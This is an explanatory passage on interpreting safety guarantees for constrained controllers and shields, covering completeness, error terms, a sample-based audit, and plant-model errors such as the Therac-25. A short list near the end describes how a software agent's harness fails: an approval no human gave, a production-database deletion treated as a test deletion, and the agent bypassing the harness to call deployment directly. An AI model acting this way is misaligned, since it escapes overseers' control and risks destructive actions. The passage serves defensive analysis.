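The theorem behind a claim shows what the supplier has proved, which may be less than a buyer assumes. For example, a buyer who hears that a text generator stays within a discounted safety budget "with probability 1" could easily take this to mean "never harmful". A buyer can find out most of what the supplier has proved by asking five questions about the theorem.

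1. *Which quantity does the theorem limit?* Compare its formula with those for the long-run, time-wise, one-step and whole-run bounds and for exclusion. Check too that it limits the harm itself and not a substitute. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that designers usually replace an endless constraint, such as never hitting an obstacle, with one that covers only a few steps.
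2. *What does the probability range over?* It may describe the runs of a fixed plant, the data sets that the supplier could have collected, or both.
3. *What has to be true of the model?* The theorem may need exact probabilities, ranges that contain them, or only a complete list of possible events.
4. *If the method finds no controller, does that prove there is none?* If so, check which class of policies the proof covers.
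5. *Is the result the greatest safe behaviour or just one safe policy?* The answer determines how much freedom an operator loses unnecessarily.

### What a failure proves

The fourth question separates completeness theorems from approximation bounds. When a completeness theorem holds, the method finds a controller if and only if one exists, so a failure proves that none exists. An approximation bound usually applies only once the method has returned a result, so a failure to find one leaves open whether a controller exists.

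Suppose the machine's owner limits average harm to 0.0003 per step. A learning program starts from "run then repair" and adjusts only what happens in the worn state. It never gets average harm below 0.00033 and reports that it found no suitable policy, although "always slow" causes no harm. If the machine can't go slow, a linear program also fails to find a suitable policy, but its failure proves that none exists.

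Yang and colleagues make this distinction precise. A *policy* is infeasible in a state if it breaks the constraint from there, while a *state* is infeasible if every policy does. In their emergency-braking example, a policy trained for 50 steps eventually violates the constraint, but training for 10,000 steps largely solves the problem. The constraint itself can also cause a failure. A controller that plans only a few steps ahead, with no condition on where the plan ends, brakes too late, but a long enough plan fixes this. Neither failure shows that the car can't stop in time.

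Linear programs avoid this ambiguity because their unknowns describe policies exactly. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros, 2024) presents an alternative algorithm for larger problems. If no policy meets the limits, the algorithm detects this and returns the policy that violates them least. An owner therefore needs to check whether the software also reported that the limits are unattainable.

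A proof of impossibility covers only the policies it considers. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) proves that its algorithm is right whenever it outputs "infeasible", but only for deterministic policies. This restriction makes no difference with one limit on expected harm, because some least harmful policy is deterministic, but it can with two limits. Suppose a run is one choice between an action that earns 10 with a 1% risk of harm and a safe action that earns nothing. The owner wants to earn at least 4 on average with a risk of at most 0.5%. Neither action meets both limits, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them earns 5 on average with a 0.5% risk.

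### What "maximally permissive" can mean

A *greatest* safe behaviour contains every other safe behaviour. A *maximal* one, such as a saturated shield, can't be enlarged, but it may not contain all the others. In a third usage, controllers are ranked by a numerical score, so which one is best depends on how the designer defined the score. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* notes that finding the controller with the best score is NP-hard.

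If the controller can tell histories apart, a greatest solution exists for exclusion and for a limit above zero on the risk of each action, because one can check that limit separately after each history. A limit on the risk over the whole run has no greatest solution in general. The same paper proves that allowing every action that at least one saturated shield allows gives exactly the optimistic shield, under which harm can become certain.

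### Five sources of shortfall

When a guarantee contains an error term, it helps to ask what would make the term smaller.

*Numerical tolerance* arises because a computer stops before it reaches the exact answer. In Gan and Mandal's method for limits on future cost, the calculation after each history may be off by ξ. Each calculation relies on the ones for later histories, so the total error can reach ξ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.0001 allows a total error of up to 0.01. More computing reduces this error, but it also matters whether the remaining error puts the policy over the limit. The algorithm by Grontas and colleagues alternates between an approximate answer that comes from a real policy but may exceed the limits and one that is within the limits but may not correspond to any policy. The two agree only as the calculation converges, so an owner who stops it early should calculate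 the policy's expected harm separately.

*Sampling error* comes from estimating probabilities with limited data. It roughly halves each time the number of samples quadruples. A robust shield accounts for this error by assuming the worst probabilities that fit the data, which reduces the reward.

*Error in a learned function*, such as a critic's estimate of future cost, is harder to control. More data may not remove it if the neural network can't represent the true function, and an owner can't measure the largest error.

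More computing and data cannot eliminate the *distance from an unattainable specification*, such as a target that fails the matching test of Pantelic and colleagues. Only changing the plant or the requirement helps, for example by giving the machine a "slow" setting.

*Accumulated violation during learning* is harm that has already happened. That harm remains even if a bound on it shows that violations become rarer and the final policy is flawless, so an owner should ask for this total separately from the risk of the finished policy.

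One bound can combine several of these. With discounted rewards, the reward bound for the robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues has a term for numerical error, a term for sampling error and a third term, γ^T. The third term arises because the proof uses a policy that switches to especially safe behaviour after T steps. Switching later shrinks this term but increases the contribution of model error. None of these terms loosens the limit on harm.

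### The methods compared

This table applies the questions to the main methods.

| Method | Requirement | Sound? | Complete? | Greatest solution? | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| classical supervisory procedure | exclusion | yes | yes | yes | complete list of events, all observed |
| deleting actions that are too risky | one-step bound on each action | yes | yes | yes | exact probabilities |
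| linear program | long-run bound | yes | yes | no, one best policy | exact probabilities, finite model (unichain for averages) |
| linear program with unknowns for each time | time-wise bound | yes | yes | no, one best policy | exact probabilities, known start, fixed number of steps |
| keeping every safe distribution safe | time-wise bound | yes | no | no | exact probabilities |
| matching with a random supervisor | exact probability of every string | yes | yes | not applicable, since the target fixes the behaviour | exact probabilities, proportional rule |
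| shield built from logs | whole-run bound | yes | yes | no, none exists in general | exact probabilities |
| shield with announced budgets | whole-run bound | yes | yes, if minimum risk is exact | yes, with suitable announcements | exact probabilities |
| robust shield from samples | whole-run bound | with stated confidence | no | no | representative samples, known transitions or a minimum probability |
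| constrained policy optimization | discounted long-run bound | up to an error term | no | no | exact updates |
| budget shield with a critic | discounted long-run bound | up to the critic's error | no | no | small critic error |
| learning with a bound on violations | total violation while learning | up to a total that grows with time | no | no | repeated episodes of fixed length |
| conformal certificate | whole-run bound for one finished policy | with stated confidence | no | no | test runs that resemble real ones |

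A method can be complete whether or not it uses probabilities. The classical procedure, the linear programs and the matching theorem all determine whether a solution exists for their own requirements, and two of the three rely on exact probabilities. The incomplete methods either replace the requirement with a stricter one, which excludes some policies that meet the original, or work from limited data, so they may fail with one sample but succeed with a larger one.

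Completeness alone doesn't make a method suitable. The linear program for a long-run bound is complete, but its policy for the machine has a 63% risk of harm in 1,000 steps. A sampled shield with a 1% whole-run limit protects the person next to the machine far better, although failing to construct one wouldn't prove that none exists.

### An audit

Suppose a supplier tests 100,000 repairs, 100 of which fail, and uses the results to build a robust shield for the machine. The supplier promises on the data sheet "at most 1% risk of harm in 1,000 steps, with 99% confidence".

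The requirement is a whole-run bound. The 1% ranges over runs and applies if the learned ranges contain the true probabilities. The 99% ranges over the data sets that the supplier could have collected. At most one data set in a hundred gives a wrong range. The theorem guarantees nothing in that case, so an auditor should assume that harm is certain. Before anyone collects the data, the probability that a future run does harm is therefore at most

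0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199,

or about 2%.

When many machines use the same shield, at most one run in a hundred does harm on average, provided the ranges are right. If the ranges are wrong, they are wrong for every machine, so buying 1,000 machines doesn't spread that risk. Using a separate data set for each machine would spread it.

An owner who wants a combined figure of at most 1% has to divide it between the two parts. An equal split is a poor choice:

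| Confidence in the data | Run risk if the ranges are right | Combined bound | Repairs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 1.99% | 7 |
| 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.9975% | 3 |
| 99.9% | 0.9% | 0.9991% | 6 |

Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9% only increases the assumed failure rate of repairs from about 0.137% to 0.144%, while halving the run risk roughly halves the number of repairs. With this much data, it is better to require very high confidence and leave most of the allowance for the runs.

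The 2% figure also depends on the model having the right structure. Suppose going slow does harm once in 100,000 steps, but the engineer has declared it impossible. After seven repairs, the machine goes slow for about 980 steps, which adds nearly 1 percentage point to the risk and brings the combined bound to about 3%. Even 100,000 tests of the slow setting would have a 37% chance of showing no harm.

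### Why completeness does not protect against a wrong model

A completeness theorem is just as vulnerable to this kind of error, because its proof takes the model as given, and both of its directions can fail in the real plant. If the model omits failed repairs, the classical procedure wrongly certifies "run then repair" as harmless. If the model includes failed repairs but real repairs never fail, the procedure wrongly rejects as unsafe every supervisor that lets the machine wear. If the machine has no "slow" setting, the procedure would then report that the task is impossible.

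Shih, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations*, stress that a supervisor's guarantee holds only for the given plant model, and they cite research on uncertain models going back to 1993. *Marking Data-Informativity and Data-Driven Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (2026) addresses the same limit. It first designs a supervisor that keeps a robot out of a danger state, then considers how to design supervisors from data when the plant model is unknown.

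In one example from Shih and colleagues, a machine puts parts into a buffer that holds only one. The supervisor prevents overflow as long as unloading always works. Suppose the model gains one transition, in which the unloading event occurs but the part stays in the buffer. The supervisor then treats the buffer as empty and lets in another part, and the buffer overflows.

The second example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses, some of them fatal. In the original model, the X-ray beam fires only when the turntable is in the right position. The safety property still holds if the operator presses "enter" repeatedly. It fails if the operator can select electron therapy by mistake and then choose the mode again, which matches the fault behind the real accidents.

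Shih and colleagues measure how much error a supervisor tolerates by adding extra transitions to the plant and checking whether the supervised plant can then reach a forbidden state. Even the buffer example has 101 possible extra transitions, and so 2¹⁰¹ combinations. Shih and colleagues therefore ask a language model to list the physically plausible transitions and check every combination of those. For the buffer, GPT-5.2 listed 18, and the supervisor tolerated 15 of them together.

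The check is exact, but only for the transitions on the list. For a communication protocol, GPT-5.2 listed 16 transitions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed 168, with only five in common. Manual inspection found that 60 of Claude's were physically possible, so GPT-5.2's list missed at least 55. A longer list is also harder to check. With Claude's lists, the calculation timed out after 24 hours for both the protocol and the buffer.

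For software agents, Gu and Zhu give five examples of how a correct theorem about the net can fail to protect the running system:

- The initial marking contains an approval that no human gave.
- The interface treats a call that deletes the production database as one that deletes the test copy.
- The list of forbidden markings omits credential leaks.
- The agent calls the deployment service directly from a command line, bypassing the harness.
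- An incident freezes releases, but nobody reports it to the harness.

The methods differ in which modelling errors they tolerate. A wrong failure rate doesn't affect a classical supervisor, as long as the model includes the failure. A robust shield tolerates errors within its specified ranges. The linear programs and the matching theorem don't allow for such errors, so an engineer who uses them should repeat the calculation with less favourable probabilities. All of these guarantees can fail if the model omits a harmful transition.

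Some errors become visible during operation. Gu and Zhu's harness stops admitting actions and alerts a human if it observes an event that the net doesn't allow at that moment. An owner can ask for the same safeguard around any controller built from a model. The safeguard can't detect unreported events, and it misses an incident reported too late, because the net still allows that incident when the report arrives.
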